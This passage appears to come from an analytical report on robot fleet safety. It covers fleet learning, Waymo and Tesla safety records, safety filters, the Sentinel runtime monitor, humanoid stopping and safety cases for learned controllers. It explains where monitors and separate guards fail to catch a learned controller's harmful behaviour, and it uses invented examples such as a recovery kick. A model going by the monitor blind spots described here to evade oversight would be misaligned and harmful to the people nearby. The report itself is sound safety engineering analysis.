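Boston Dynamics' engineers decide which falls to recreate. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), published in October by Chao Yu, Shu'ang Yu and colleagues, describes Collective Experience Learning, a method that automates more of this work. The researchers, from Tsinghua University and the companies AgiBot and Infinigence AI, used two-armed AgiBot robots on five tabletop tasks, such as folding a T-shirt and packing a phone into its box.

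The robots learned by imitating the fleet's own successful attempts, not by reinforcement learning. People first produced a starting controller by demonstrating each task and taking over when a robot went wrong. After that, the robots worked without demonstrations or corrections. Operators monitored safety, marked each attempt as a success or a failure, and reset the table.

The successful attempts from all the robots went into a shared store. When an attempt failed, the algorithm took up to three seconds of camera images and joint positions from shortly before the end. It searched the store for the ten successful attempts that contained the most similar moments, and made those passages more likely to come up in training:

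$$w_i \leftarrow 0.88\,w_i + m_i \qquad\qquad P(i) = \frac{w_i}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here $w_i$ is the weight of a one-second passage of actions, $m_i$ is the fraction of it that overlaps with a match, and $P(i)$ is the chance that training draws it. A new passage has a weight of 0.5. One full match raises the weight to 1.44, and no match lowers it to 0.44, so training draws matched passages about three times as often as unmatched ones. If robots keep fumbling the lid of the phone box, the controller trains more on successful lid placements by any robot.

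In one working day, 96 robots made 9,834 attempts. The researchers then tested the controllers on two robots that had supplied no training data, with 60 attempts on each. This was a useful check because robots of the same model differ. During the 96-robot run, some robots succeeded in most of their attempts while others failed in most of theirs.

| Task | Success before fleet learning | After learning with 8 robots | After learning with the largest fleet |
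|---|---|---|---|
| Flower arrangement | 98.3% | 99.2% | 99.2% (16 robots) |
| Clothes folding | 85.8% | 94.2% | 98.3% (16 robots) |
| Phone charging | 60.0% | 95.0% | 97.5% (16 robots) |
| Stool assembly | 81.7% | 75.0% | 93.3% (32 robots) |
| Phone packaging | 79.2% | 70.8% | 98.3% (96 robots) |

These large improvements are the most direct evidence for the fleet view. The reason the larger fleets did better is less clear. Every robot collected data for the same length of time, so a larger fleet also supplied more data. Eight robots working twelve times as long might have done as well as 96, or the variety among 96 machines might have been essential.

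Pooling experience did not always help. With 16 robots, phone packaging reached 86.7%, but when the researchers switched off the search for relevant successes and drew from the store evenly, it reached 64.2%, well below where it started. The two declines with eight robots in the table are small enough to be chance, but phone packaging fell to 50.8% with four robots, a drop too large to be chance.

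The final phone-packaging controller succeeded in 118 of 120 attempts. A 95% confidence interval puts the true failure rate between about one in 200 and one in 17. That may be good enough for packing phones, but 120 attempts are too few to show much about rare events. All the robots were the same model and worked at one site, and each task had its own controller. Yu and colleagues leave broader tasks, mixed fleets and longer deployments to future work.

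### Waymo's injury record

Driverless cars provide much better evidence about harm. By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. This figure is for the whole vehicle, so it does not show whether or how much reinforcement learning contributed to the driving.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
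| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

Waymo's crash counts come from reports it must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. They include crashes that were somebody else's fault. The crash rates for human drivers come from police crash records and estimates of how far people drive in the same areas. Waymo excludes freeways from the human figures and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, since crash rates vary a lot between neighbourhoods.

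Waymo raises the human rate for injury crashes because NHTSA estimates that 32% of them are not reported to the police. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's rate would still be about 74% lower. The airbag comparison has no such correction and shows a reduction of 82%.

The figure for serious injuries is less certain because it is based on only about three Waymo crashes, compared with about 58 predicted from the human rate. Waymo classifies these crashes from police reports and marks a case as unknown if it can't obtain the report in time. A few missing cases could change the percentage noticeably, but they would not eliminate the difference.

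The human average also includes drunk and distracted drivers and old cars with fewer safety features. Sober, attentive drivers would be a harder standard to beat, but their mileage is hard to estimate. The comparison does not adjust for the time of day, and none of the cities gets much snow. Waymo's researchers published the method in a peer-reviewed paper, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), when the cars had driven 56.7 million miles. The crash reports are public, so outsiders can repeat the analysis.

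Waymo's safety record is strong evidence that a fleet running shared software can injure far fewer people than human drivers do, but weaker evidence that the fleet's size is the reason. The cars might be safer because they have better sensors or never get tired, and the comparison is with human drivers rather than with Waymo's own software when its fleet was smaller.

A good average can also hide a shared fault. If one fault had caused ten more injury crashes over those 271.3 million miles, the rate would have risen from 0.67 to 0.71 per million miles, and the reduction would have gone from 82% to 81%. Waymo has recalled its software over specific faults despite this record. The company uses a separate safety case, not this comparison, to decide whether a new version is safe enough to release.

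### What fleet data can miss

Manufacturers can correct only what they notice, and their measurements are often about whether the robot does its job. In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, a robot failed the flower task if it knocked over the vase or moved it by more than two centimetres, and failed the stool task if it poked the table. These rules catch some clumsy behaviour, but they don't measure how close the robot came to a person or how hard it would have hit one.

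Suppose a robot swings its elbow through the space beside the table while reaching for a lid. If the box is packed correctly, the operator marks the attempt as a success. The swing then goes into the shared store as something to imitate, and the whole fleet may learn it. Operators could mark such attempts as failures, but someone would first have to tell them to look for this movement.

The invented recovery kick would be even harder to catch, because a dashboard that counted falls would show it as an improvement. More testing would reinforce that impression unless somebody was standing close enough to be kicked.

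Boston Dynamics acknowledges that retraining protects only against "failure modes we've already seen". The engineers must also be able to reproduce the failure in a simulator. If a robot falls because a wet cardboard box collapses under its foot, and the simulator can't model wet cardboard, they can't turn the fall into a training scenario.

How much this matters depends on the number of different triggers. Suppose two fleets each have one dangerous event per 1,000 hours. The first fleet's events come from ten triggers that each arise once in 10,000 hours, while the second's come from 10,000 triggers that each arise once in ten million hours. Correcting ten triggers would eliminate all the dangerous events in the first fleet but only 0.1% of those in the second.

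Retraining may work better than adding a hand-written rule for each accident, mainly because a controller that learns to recover from one kind of slip may also recover from similar ones. Fall rates from successive releases of Spot would show how far one correction carries over to other situations.

### When the update is the fault

The software updates that correct faults across a fleet can also introduce new ones. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021), filed with NHTSA, describes a driver-assistance update that the company sent late on 23 October 2021 to customers testing an early version of its "Full Self-Driving" software. By the next morning, drivers were reporting false collision warnings and sudden automatic braking, which could cause rear-end collisions.

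Tesla responded within hours. It cancelled the update on cars that had not yet installed it. On the affected cars, it switched off the warnings and automatic braking, restored an earlier version of the software, or both. By Sunday evening, its engineers could reproduce the fault at will and had written a correction. They tested it overnight and began sending it out on Monday morning. By the end of that week, all but 17 of the cars had it.

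The problem was an ordinary software error, and there is no indication that training caused it. If a car woke from a standby mode in which one of its two computer chips was asleep, the chips could stop communicating. The video-processing neural networks then ran irregularly, and the car miscalculated the speed of other vehicles. An update can therefore make a learned component malfunction without changing its weights.

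Both sides can use this case. The update put the same fault into 11,728 vehicles, according to Tesla's amended report of December 2021. But having that many cars also helped Tesla find the fault. The company received 39 reports that were, or might have been, related to it, about one for every 300 cars, and knew of no crashes or injuries. If Tesla had first tried the update on 100 cars for the same length of time, it would probably have received no reports.

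Manufacturers can release an update in stages to limit how many robots receive a new fault, but a small first stage is also less likely to reveal the fault. They could compensate by running the first stage for longer, but the rest of the fleet would keep the old faults in the meantime. Urgent corrections therefore get the least testing in use, and they also change the controller that any earlier certificate covered.

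Tesla had advantages that a robot manufacturer might lack. The fault triggered a chime and a message on the display, and each car had a driver who could complain. A robot that had started to kick after a shove would give no such warning, and if the first few kicks hit nobody, there might be nothing to report. Tesla could also switch off automatic braking while people kept driving. A humanoid can't stay upright without its balance controller, so its manufacturer would need an earlier version to restore or a safe way to bring the robot to the ground.

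## The view that an independent safety system can contain an untrusted controller

A lift has a brake that grips the guide rails when the car descends too fast, regardless of what the motor is doing or why the car is speeding. Many safety engineers would protect people from learned controllers in the same way. They would assume that the controller may do almost anything and put a simple, separate mechanism between it and the people nearby. Every robot in the fleet would have this mechanism, which would limit the harm from their shared fault without removing it.

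In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) note that a computer running a critical machine may have to fail less than once in a billion demands. Testing alone can't demonstrate that, so engineers also rely on a near-complete understanding of how the software works. Bloomfield and Rushby consider such an understanding infeasible for machine learning at present, because the inner workings come from training and are opaque. They would therefore focus mainly on tolerating faults in the learned part, using simpler systems to guard it and conventionally engineered systems to guard those. Engineers already use similar methods for off-the-shelf software whose origins they can't check.

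Some invented numbers illustrate the appeal of this view. Suppose a learned controller commands a dangerous movement once in 1,000 hours, and a separate stop fails to block one in 10,000 of those movements. If the two failures are independent, a dangerous movement gets through once in ten million hours. Nobody could test the controller to that standard directly, but testing each part to its own much lower standard is feasible. Now suppose that in 1% of the dangerous cases, whatever caused the controller's error also disables the stop. Dangerous movements then get through about once in 100,000 hours, a hundred times as often. So nearly all the benefit depends on the two parts failing independently.

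### Stops and limits on speed and force

The simplest mechanism is an emergency stop. A category 0 stop cuts power to the motors at once. A category 1 stop keeps the power on while the machine brakes, then cuts it. A category 2 stop brakes the machine and leaves the power on. A stop counts as safety-rated only if there is evidence that its parts rarely fail. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* describes a separate safety computer on an earlier Digit that met "performance level d", which allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours.

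A robot can also slow down before anyone presses a button. Under speed and separation monitoring, it must come to a complete stop before a person could touch it. Power and force limiting allows contact if the moving part carries too little energy to cause pain or injury. Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025) applied such energy limits to a robot arm in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*. The limit was 0.265 joules for a gripper that might strike a free hand, 0.014 joules if it might clamp the hand against something, and 0.001 joules for a fork near the eye.

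Kinetic energy is half the mass times the speed squared. If the moving part of an arm has an effective mass of 4 kg, these limits allow speeds of 0.36, 0.08 and 0.02 metres per second, all slower than a person's hand moves when reaching for a cup.

Limits like these suit the invented recovery kick, in which a robot throws out a leg after a shove. A leg with an effective mass of 5 kg has 22.5 joules of kinetic energy at 3 metres per second but only 2.5 joules at 1 metre per second. The electronics that drive the motors can enforce a speed limit without detecting people, even if nobody knows what triggers the kick. One setting would weaken every such kick across the fleet, including those nobody has discovered.

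The same setting would also slow the steps that keep the robot upright. A common simplification treats a walking robot as a single mass at a constant height $h$ above a small foot. After a shove gives the body a speed $v$, the robot comes to rest if it puts its other foot down at the right distance from the first:

$$d = v\sqrt{\frac{h}{g}}\; e^{\,t\sqrt{g/h}}$$

Here $g$ is the acceleration of gravity and $t$ is the time the foot takes to land. The distance grows exponentially because a tipping body falls faster and faster. With a height of 0.9 metres and a longest step of 0.4 metres, a foot moving at 3 metres per second completes the step in 0.13 seconds, and the robot can recover from a shove of up to 0.85 metres per second. If the foot is limited to 1 metre per second, the robot can recover only from shoves of up to 0.35 metres per second. Real robots can withstand harder shoves because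 they also use their ankles, arms and further steps, but a limit strict enough to make the kick harmless will still cause some falls.

### Switching to a simpler controller

A second mechanism replaces the learned controller when it behaves unsafely. In the Simplex architecture, which computer scientists at Carnegie Mellon University developed in the 1990s, an advanced controller normally runs the machine, and a simpler, thoroughly analysed one is ready to take over. A small program monitors the machine and chooses between them.

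The program needs a description of the recoverable region, which is the set of states from which the simple controller can still keep the machine safe. At each check, it calculates which states the advanced controller could bring the machine to before the next check. If any of them lies outside the region, it switches to the simple controller immediately, since waiting until the machine is in danger would be too late. The advanced controller can be as complicated as its designers like, because the safety argument covers only the simple controller, the region and the switch.

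An independent safety system works well when a simple controller can bring the machine to a safe state from most situations. A robot arm needs little more than a brake, but a walking robot needs a simple controller that can keep it walking. The obvious candidate is model predictive control, the hand-engineered method that many legged robots used before learned controllers, but it isn't very simple. The hand-written code that Figure AI replaced with a neural network was more than 100,000 lines long.

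The recoverable region may also be small. Suppose the simple controller steps more cautiously and takes 0.3 seconds to put a foot down. By the formula above, it can recover only if a shove moves the robot's body at no more than 0.49 metres per second, while the fast-stepping learned controller can recover at up to 0.85. If someone bumps into the robot and its body moves at 0.7, it is outside the simple controller's recoverable region. The robot would fall if the safety system switched to the simple controller, so the designer would have to leave the learned controller in charge. But a hard shove also triggers the kick, so the untrusted controller would be running when people most need protection from it.

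### Filtering each command

A safety filter adjusts the controller's commands instead of replacing the controller. It lets a safe command through and otherwise substitutes the nearest safe one. One way to define "safe" is a control barrier function, $h(s)$, a number that is positive when the state $s$ is safe and zero at the edge of danger. (This $h$ is not the height used earlier.) Or (2026), in *Silent Failures in Physical AI*, gives the usual condition on an action $a$:

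$$\dot{h}(s,a) + \alpha(h(s)) \ge 0$$

The first term is the rate at which $h$ changes. The function $\alpha$ is zero at zero and increases with $h$, and the simplest choice is a constant $\gamma$ times $h$. A machine far from danger may therefore approach it quickly, but the permitted rate of approach falls as $h$ shrinks and reaches zero at the edge, where $h$ is zero.

Or works out a stopping distance for a mobile robot in a warehouse aisle. The robot moves at 1.2 metres per second, reacts after 0.25 seconds, brakes at 1.6 metres per second squared and keeps a margin of 0.2 metres:

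$$1.2 \times 0.25 + \frac{1.2^2}{2 \times 1.6} + 0.2 = 0.30 + 0.45 + 0.20 = 0.95 \text{ metres}$$

We can turn this into a barrier function by letting $h$ be the distance to a person minus the stopping distance. If the person stands still and $\gamma$ is 1 per second, the condition limits the robot's acceleration $u$ to:

$$u \le \frac{\gamma h - v}{\tau + v/b}$$

Here $v$ is the speed, $\tau$ the reaction time and $b$ the braking strength. At 1.2 metres per second, the denominator is exactly one second.

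| Distance to the person (m) | $h$ (m) | Highest acceleration allowed (m/s²) | Effect on a robot told to hold its speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 1.55 | +0.35 | None |
| 1.5 | 0.55 | −0.65 | It starts to brake |
| 0.95 | 0 | −1.20 | It brakes hard |

The robot takes one second to stop. If the person walks towards it at 1.6 metres per second, a speed that machine-safety standards commonly assume, they cover 1.6 metres in that time, so the robot needs 2.55 metres of room instead of 0.95.

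On a wheeled robot, the safety filter can send its command straight to the brakes. On a humanoid, where the filter acts matters more. If it limits the walking speed that the operator requests, the learned controller still has to carry out the slowdown and can still kick while doing so. If the filter instead acts on the joint commands that leave the controller, it can block the kick, but it then needs a model of balance good enough to avoid tipping the robot over. Building that model involves much of the difficulty of writing a walking controller by hand.

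### A filter tested on a real arm

Römer and colleagues found another problem with barrier filters. A filter that steers a robot away from a person may take it into positions that never came up in training, where the learned controller performs badly. Their alternative, path-consistent safety filtering, keeps the robot on the path the controller has chosen and only slows it down.

The controller outputs a short sequence of movements, and the software joins them into a smooth path. A thousand times a second, the software calculates everywhere the person could be, given a maximum speed and a known measurement error, and where the arm would be if it continued for a moment and then braked. If the two regions don't overlap, or the arm would be slow enough to be harmless at contact, the arm continues. Otherwise it carries out the last stop that passed the check, so it always has a verified stop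 available.

The researchers tested this on a Franka FR3, an arm fixed in place, in three tasks: sorting blocks while a person removed some of them, taking a block from a moving hand, and putting a fork into a mouth. For safety, they used a printed face with a hole for the mouth in the feeding runs they measured. The controllers had learned by imitating people, not by reinforcement learning.

Without the filter, the arm broke the safety rules 56% of the time. The rules count any moment when a harmful contact was possible, so a violation does not necessarily mean the arm hit someone. With the filter, there were no violations in 120 runs, and the success rate was about the same (80%, against 79% without it). In the sorting task, the success rate was only 43% with a barrier filter, against 80% with the path-consistent filter.

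These results are good and should carry over to other arms with learned controllers, including those trained by reinforcement learning, but they carry over less well to walking. The researchers left speed out of the controller's inputs so that slowing down would not produce unfamiliar inputs. A balance controller needs speeds, and the one that Wu and colleagues describe receives the speed of every joint. A walking robot also can't pause in mid-stride the way an arm can pause anywhere on its path.

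### Detecting failure while it happens

A runtime monitor checks for signs that the controller is failing. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) describes one called Sentinel, first published in 2024. Sentinel has two parts because controllers fail in different ways.

The first part looks for erratic behaviour. Many learned controllers predict several movements ahead, carry out the first few and then predict again, so successive predictions overlap in time. If one prediction goes left round an obstacle and the next goes right, they disagree. The monitor adds up these disagreements:

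$$\eta_t = \sum_{i} D(\pi_i, \pi_{i+1})$$

Here $\pi_i$ and $\pi_{i+1}$ are the overlapping portions of two successive predictions, each a distribution over possible movements, and $D$ measures how much they differ. The monitor raises an alarm when the sum exceeds a threshold. Agia set this threshold so that about 95% of successful runs stayed below it.

Some robots fail without being erratic, for example by putting an object in the wrong place. For these cases, the second part sends GPT-4o, a general-purpose AI model, video of the robot and a description of the task, and prompts it to judge whether the robot is making progress.

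Agia tested Sentinel on a real robot that pushed a chair into place, again with a controller trained by imitation. Sentinel caught all ten failures and raised one false alarm in ten successful runs. With only ten failures, the true detection rate could be as low as about 70%. Sentinel took 9.6 seconds on average to detect a failure, which may be soon enough to correct a badly placed chair but is far too slow to prevent a blow or a fall.

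Harm that a robot carries out competently is also hard for this kind of monitor to detect. A well-learned kick would follow a consistent plan, and the robot would continue its task afterwards, so neither part of the monitor would necessarily raise an alarm. People would also have to deal with up to 5,000 false alarms a day if 1,000 robots each performed 100 tasks a day and 5% of successful runs caused an alarm.

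### Stopping a robot that has to balance

All these mechanisms need a safe action to take once they detect danger. For most machines that is easy. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a failed train that comes to a halt. Cutting the power normally makes a stationary robot arm safe, as Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* points out, but a humanoid without power falls over.

Digit 5, Agility's latest humanoid, weighs 129 kg and is 1.81 metres tall. If a power cut made it tip about its feet like a rigid rod, starting from a lean of five degrees, it would reach the floor in about 1.3 seconds. Its top would land at about 7 metres per second, and the fall would release about 1,100 joules, more than 4,000 times the energy that Römer and colleagues allowed for contact with a free hand. These figures are rough because a real robot would bend at the knees and hips, but they show that a power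 cut can be far more dangerous than the movement it was meant to prevent.

In such an accident, every part could work as designed. The stop would cut the power when someone came too close, and the motors would go limp. Bloomfield and Rushby call this a system failure, because the harm comes from an unforeseen interaction between parts that each meet their requirements.

Cutting the power may still be right in some emergencies. If a robot is already thrashing beside someone, a fall may be less dangerous than the thrashing. People ended the Unitree H1 incident of May 2025 by cutting the power.

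Agility previously used a category 1 stop. According to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*, the motors kept their power until the robot could stop gently without falling over. This is an improvement, but something has to balance the robot until it stops. If the learned controller does this, the emergency stop works only as long as the controller does. A designer could add a timer that cuts the power after a second or two regardless, which would guarantee that the movement ends, but the robot might fall.

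A robot can also kneel or sit, which lowers its centre of mass and gives it a wider base. Once it is down, it can rest without power. Or it can make a controlled fall, folding its legs, turning its softer parts towards the floor and tipping away from people. Folding spreads the impact over a longer distance, though it doesn't remove the energy of the fall. The average force would be about 23,000 newtons if Digit 5 came to rest within 5 centimetres, but about 2,300 newtons if it took 50 centimetres.

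| Response | What has to keep working | Energy that a fall could still release (estimates for Digit 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the power | Only the switch | 1,100 joules, released at once |
| Stop and stand | Balance control, for as long as the robot stands | 1,100 joules |
| Kneel | Balance control, until the robot is down | About 600 joules halfway down, and little once it rests on the floor |
| Fall in a controlled way | Fall detection and the joint motors, for about a second | 1,100 joules, spread over a longer distance |

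Kneeling seems best when the robot has time to do it. A robot that has already lost its balance can't kneel, so it also needs a way to fall. It has to detect where a person is to fall away from them.

A manufacturer can check its design by asking, for each hazard, what would prevent it if the controller issued the worst possible command. Limits in the motor drives still work against a hard kick, and a separate person detector with its own brake protects people from a wheeled robot that drives at them. Keeping people out of reach may be the only fully independent protection against a humanoid that throws itself off balance, which is why most humanoids have worked behind barriers. Before Digit 5 appeared, Melonee Wise of Agility said in Tech Briefs, "There are zero 'cooperatively safe' humanoid robots."

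### Agility's kneeling robot

Agility unveiled Digit 5 in September 2026 as a humanoid that can share a floor with people. Quartz (2026) reported that existing safety systems tend to freeze or slow a robot as soon as someone comes near, which loses a lot of working time in a busy warehouse. Digit 5 can respond in more ways, by walking around a person, standing still to let them pass, or sitting down if they come very close. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a promotional video in which the robot drops to its knees when someone comes round a corner.

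According to techAU's *Agility Robotics lifts the cage*, a separate safety controller triggers these responses. The decision to kneel, at least, is therefore made in the way Bloomfield and Rushby recommend, but the movement itself may be less independent. The Robot Report describes a learned whole-body controller that Agility trained to keep Digit balanced, and the same controller may also lower the robot to its knees. If so, a fault in the controller could spoil the kneel just when the safety system triggers it. A separate hand-written kneeling routine would avoid this, but it would have to work from whatever posture and speed the learned controller had produced.

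The robot also needs enough time to stop safely. Someone who walks round a corner two metres away at 1.6 metres per second reaches it in 1.25 seconds. In that time, the robot has to detect the person, end its current step and kneel, possibly while holding a load of up to 23 kg. If it can't, the person arrives while it is still moving. The warning distance and the time needed to kneel would therefore be more informative than the video.

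Customers are due to get early access to Digit 5 in the first half of 2027, so no injury record exists yet. Agility's chief technology officer, Pras Velagapudi, described the computing hardware as part of a safety file that the company is still building, according to TecnoAndroid's *Digit 5 di Agility Robotics si accovaccia per evitare gli urti*. The relevant international standard, ISO 25785-1, is also unfinished. But the robot is a clear advance on earlier ones. Agility Robotics says in *Built for the Real World* that its third-generation Digit had only a remote emergency stop to provide functional safety.

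Nvidia supplies the computing hardware that Digit 5 uses to detect people. In June 2026 the company announced Halos for Robotics, a set of safety components adapted from its work on driverless cars (NVIDIA, 2026). The set includes an industrial computer called IGX Thor, a base layer of safety software called Halos Core, and a design that uses cameras mounted around the building to control what a robot does. Agility is the first company to build parts of it into a humanoid. According to Business Report, the redundancy is meant to let one system override another that misreads a situation.

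Nvidia also runs an externally accredited inspection laboratory that prepares its partners' robots for certification by other bodies. The company cites more than 18,000 engineering years of work on vehicle safety, as well as assessments of its safety processes by the German testing organisations TÜV SÜD and TÜV Rheinland. This is a serious foundation, but it provides little evidence of how often a humanoid robot in a crowded aisle will fail to detect a person.

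### When both systems depend on the same sensors

A safety system that responds to people has to detect them. If it uses the same cameras as the learned controller, a dirty lens can blind both. Even with separate cameras, two neural networks trained on similar pictures may both miss a person crouching behind a pallet. In the invented example at the start of this section, a shared cause of failure in only 1% of dangerous cases made the arrangement a hundred times worse.

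Mathematical guarantees don't remove the problem. Or points out that a barrier condition does not by itself establish whether the estimated state is correct. (Or runs a company, STATE16, and argues for a separate layer that authorises each action.) In the warehouse example, the robot needs 0.95 metres to stop. If a pallet hides part of the aisle and only 0.8 metres are reliably clear, the robot should slow down or stop. But a filter working from an out-of-date map might calculate a clearance of 3 metres and let the robot continue. The proof for the path-consistent filter likewise assumes that each person's measured position is correct to within a known error.

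Like the controller, a person detector is copied to every robot in the fleet. If it fails to detect people in dark clothing against a dark shelf, the safety system has that fault on every robot.

Misperception can make a normally cautious response harmful. Yang and colleagues describe a driverless taxi that dragged a pedestrian across a San Francisco street. Its perception software misclassified the situation, and the car began to pull over, as cars usually should after a collision, when it should have stayed where it was. Yang and colleagues do not attribute the error to a component trained by reinforcement learning, but a humanoid that kneels onto someone lying at its feet would be making the same kind of mistake.

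Bloomfield and Rushby accept that many guards will need machine learning to perceive their surroundings. They propose reducing the trust placed in it, for example by using different kinds of sensors and restricting each perception system to narrow conditions in which engineers can check it. A laser scanner doesn't fail for the same reasons as a camera, and a pressure mat detects a person without recognising anything. Or's proposal would allow an action only if it is safe for every state that fits the uncertain measurements, so a robot with a poor view has to move more slowly.

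Some protections don't need to detect people. A cap on leg speed or motor torque, for example, works even in the dark. It still needs sensors in the joints, but those are cheap to duplicate and much easier to test than a system that recognises people. This is a good reason to rely on such caps wherever the robot can still do its job within them, and to use the person detector only for hazards the caps can't address.

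### Gentle movements that still do harm

Limits on speed and force don't prevent a robot from doing something senseless slowly and gently. The hypothetical warehouse robot that learned to carry boxes to the brightest spot might block a fire exit with them. If it put each box down softly and touched no one, it would never trigger a contact limit. A robot could also leave a cloth on a hot stove or hand a knife to a toddler while staying within these limits.

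Engineers can add further rules, such as marking the exit as a zone where the robot must not put anything down, which the safety system can enforce from the robot's position alone. Or's proposed layer would require every action to pass checks of this kind, as well as checks on the task, the timing and the quality of the sensor data. But each rule covers only a danger that somebody has already thought of. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that tolerating faults depends on well-defined safety requirements, because without them a system cannot detect that an error has occurred.

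How well an independent safety system can contain a controller depends on what the controller decides. If it only walks where an operator sends it, it can hurt people mainly by hitting them, falling on them or crushing them, and physical limits address at least the hitting and crushing. A controller that chooses which objects to pick up and where to leave them can do harm in many more ways. Some of these depend on facts that no joint sensor or laser scanner measures, such as whether a bottle contains water or bleach.

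## The view that the learned controller itself can be certified

Robots that run copies of the same controller share its faults, but evidence about the controller also applies to all of them. If someone could show that a set of weights never swings a leg dangerously in a certain kind of warehouse, the result would hold for every robot using those weights in such a warehouse, as long as its hardware was working properly. A certificate could also help where a separate stop can't, because a humanoid may need its learned controller to stop without falling over.

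In certification, an independent body examines the evidence and confirms that a product meets a stated standard. For conventional safety software, much of that evidence comes from reviewers comparing the code with engineers' written description of what each part must do. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, 2024), a technical report, points out that the behaviour of machine-learning functions comes less from a specification and more from data. Reviewers cannot compare a controller's 700,000 weights with a written requirement as they would compare code. *Rethinking Robustness Assessment* (2024), a paper on four-legged robots, notes that neural controllers are often a "black box" even to their developers, who find the controllers' failures hard to predict.

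So the evidence has to be about what the controller does. Supporters of certification hope to build it from a list of dangerous movements, training records, test results and, where possible, mathematical proof.

### Scoring and finding hazards

A common way to rank hazards is failure modes and effects analysis. Engineers list the ways a part can fail and give each failure three scores from 1 to 10. Severity measures how bad the result would be, occurrence how often the failure happens, and detection how likely it is to escape notice, so a 10 means that checks would almost certainly miss it. The product of the scores sets the priority:

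$$\text{priority} = \text{severity} \times \text{occurrence} \times \text{detection}$$

Suppose a battery fault could start a deadly fire, but it is very rare and a temperature alarm always catches it in time. It scores 10 × 1 × 1 = 10. If a robot's grippers very occasionally leave a faint scuff on a box, and no inspection would find it, that scores 1 × 1 × 10 = 10. The two failures get the same priority, although only the fire can kill someone. Nine different combinations of scores give 10, and a team can't tell from the product alone which one produced it. A sensible team therefore looks at every high-severity failure first, whatever its product. In 2019 the American and German car industries replaced the product in their joint handbook with a table that gives severity the most weight.

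With a learned controller, two of the three scores are also largely guesses. The invented recovery kick might get an 8 for severity and a 10 for detection, since fall statistics would not reveal it. The total is then 80 if the engineers think the trigger is very rare, and 800 if they think it is common. Fleet size also matters, because a trigger rare enough to score 1 for a single robot can occur every few weeks in a fleet of 1,500.

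A hazard and operability study helps to find hazards in the first place. Chemical engineers developed the method for process plants. A team takes each quantity in a design, such as a flow or a temperature, and combines it with guide words such as "more", "late" and "reverse". For each combination, the team asks what could cause the deviation and what would follow from it. Applied to a walking robot, the method might produce a table like this one:

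| Quantity | Guide word | Deviation | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leg speed | More | A leg swings out at full speed after a shove | It hits a bystander |
| Foot position | Other than | The foot lands on something other than the floor | It crushes a hand or a foot |
| Step timing | Late | The recovery step comes too late | The robot falls on somebody |
| Walking direction | Reverse | The robot steps backwards when told to stop | It pins somebody against a rack |
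| Joint torque | No | The legs go limp | The robot collapses |

The first row describes the kick, which the team can write down before any robot has kicked and without knowing what in the network would cause it. This suits learned controllers well, because their outputs are few and easy to name, unlike their triggers. But the study doesn't show whether the controller will ever produce the movement, or how often. It can also miss harm that needs several small deviations at once, and a team that thinks only about collisions will miss the boxes in front of the fire exit.

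### A safety case for one walking controller

A safety case connects such hazards to evidence. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) defines it in the usual way, as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment. No manufacturer appears to have published a safety case for a learned walking controller, so the following example is invented.

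The case starts with a claim specific enough to test. For example, the claim could be that, on dry and level concrete, after any shove that changes the body's speed by up to 0.5 metres per second, the robot stays up and neither foot moves faster than 1.5 metres per second. "The robot is safe" would be too vague. By the simplified stepping formula used earlier, a foot speed of 1.5 metres per second is just enough to recover from the largest of these shoves. A leg with an effective mass of 5 kg would then carry up to 5.6 joules of kinetic energy, so the case also needs separate evidence that a kick with that much energy does not injure a shin.

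The training evidence would include the reward function with its penalty for fast leg movement, the ranges of friction and shoves in the simulator, and measurements of how closely the simulated legs matched real ones. This evidence makes it plausible that the controller learned the right behaviour, but training can fail to produce the behaviour its designers rewarded, as with Bora's two-footed "leg lift".

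To gather the test evidence, testers would shove the robot in every direction and at every point in its stride, mostly in simulation but sometimes on real robots. They should record the highest foot speed in each run, because an average would hide a single kick. They need more runs to rule out rarer failures.

The claim also assumes that the floor stays dry, the motors deliver at least 70% of their rated strength, nobody hangs the robot from a crane, and the robot runs exactly the weights that the testers used. If rain blows in through a loading door and wets the floor, the claim no longer covers the robot, however good the evidence was. Somebody at the warehouse has to check the floor, and the safety case should name that person.

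Writing down the full argument for certifying a controller lets an outsider identify the weakest step, which is very hard to do from a set of weights and a video. The written argument doesn't make the controller any safer by itself.

### The York method

Researchers at the University of York developed AMLAS, a method for building safety cases for machine-learning components. It has six stages: setting the scope, turning safety requirements into requirements for the learned component, managing data, training, verification, and deployment. Each stage produces part of the safety argument and the evidence for it. If a stage fails, the team returns to an earlier one.

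The original method was for networks that learn from a fixed collection of examples. In reinforcement learning the controller generates its own data by acting, so there is no such collection to inspect. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) therefore changes the third stage to produce a training plan, an internal test plan and a verification plan. An independent team writes the verification plan, and the developers can't see it while they work.

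They demonstrated the method on a simulated two-wheeled delivery vehicle whose controller took 48 range readings as input and output two wheel speeds. The vehicle had to reach a goal before its energy ran out, avoid an obstacle and stay out of unsafe zones. A hazard and operability study found that about 20 time steps in those zones during one mission could put the goods at substantial risk. The developers tested the trained controller from random starting positions. The verification team did the same and then added runs that began close to the obstacle.

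| Measure | Requirement | Developers' test (1,000 runs) | Independent test (500 runs) | Starts near the obstacle (250 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | At least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Average time in unsafe zones | At most 20 steps | 15.9 | 15.5 | 23.5 |
| Hit the obstacle | At most 10% | 7.6% | 5.4% | 7.6% |

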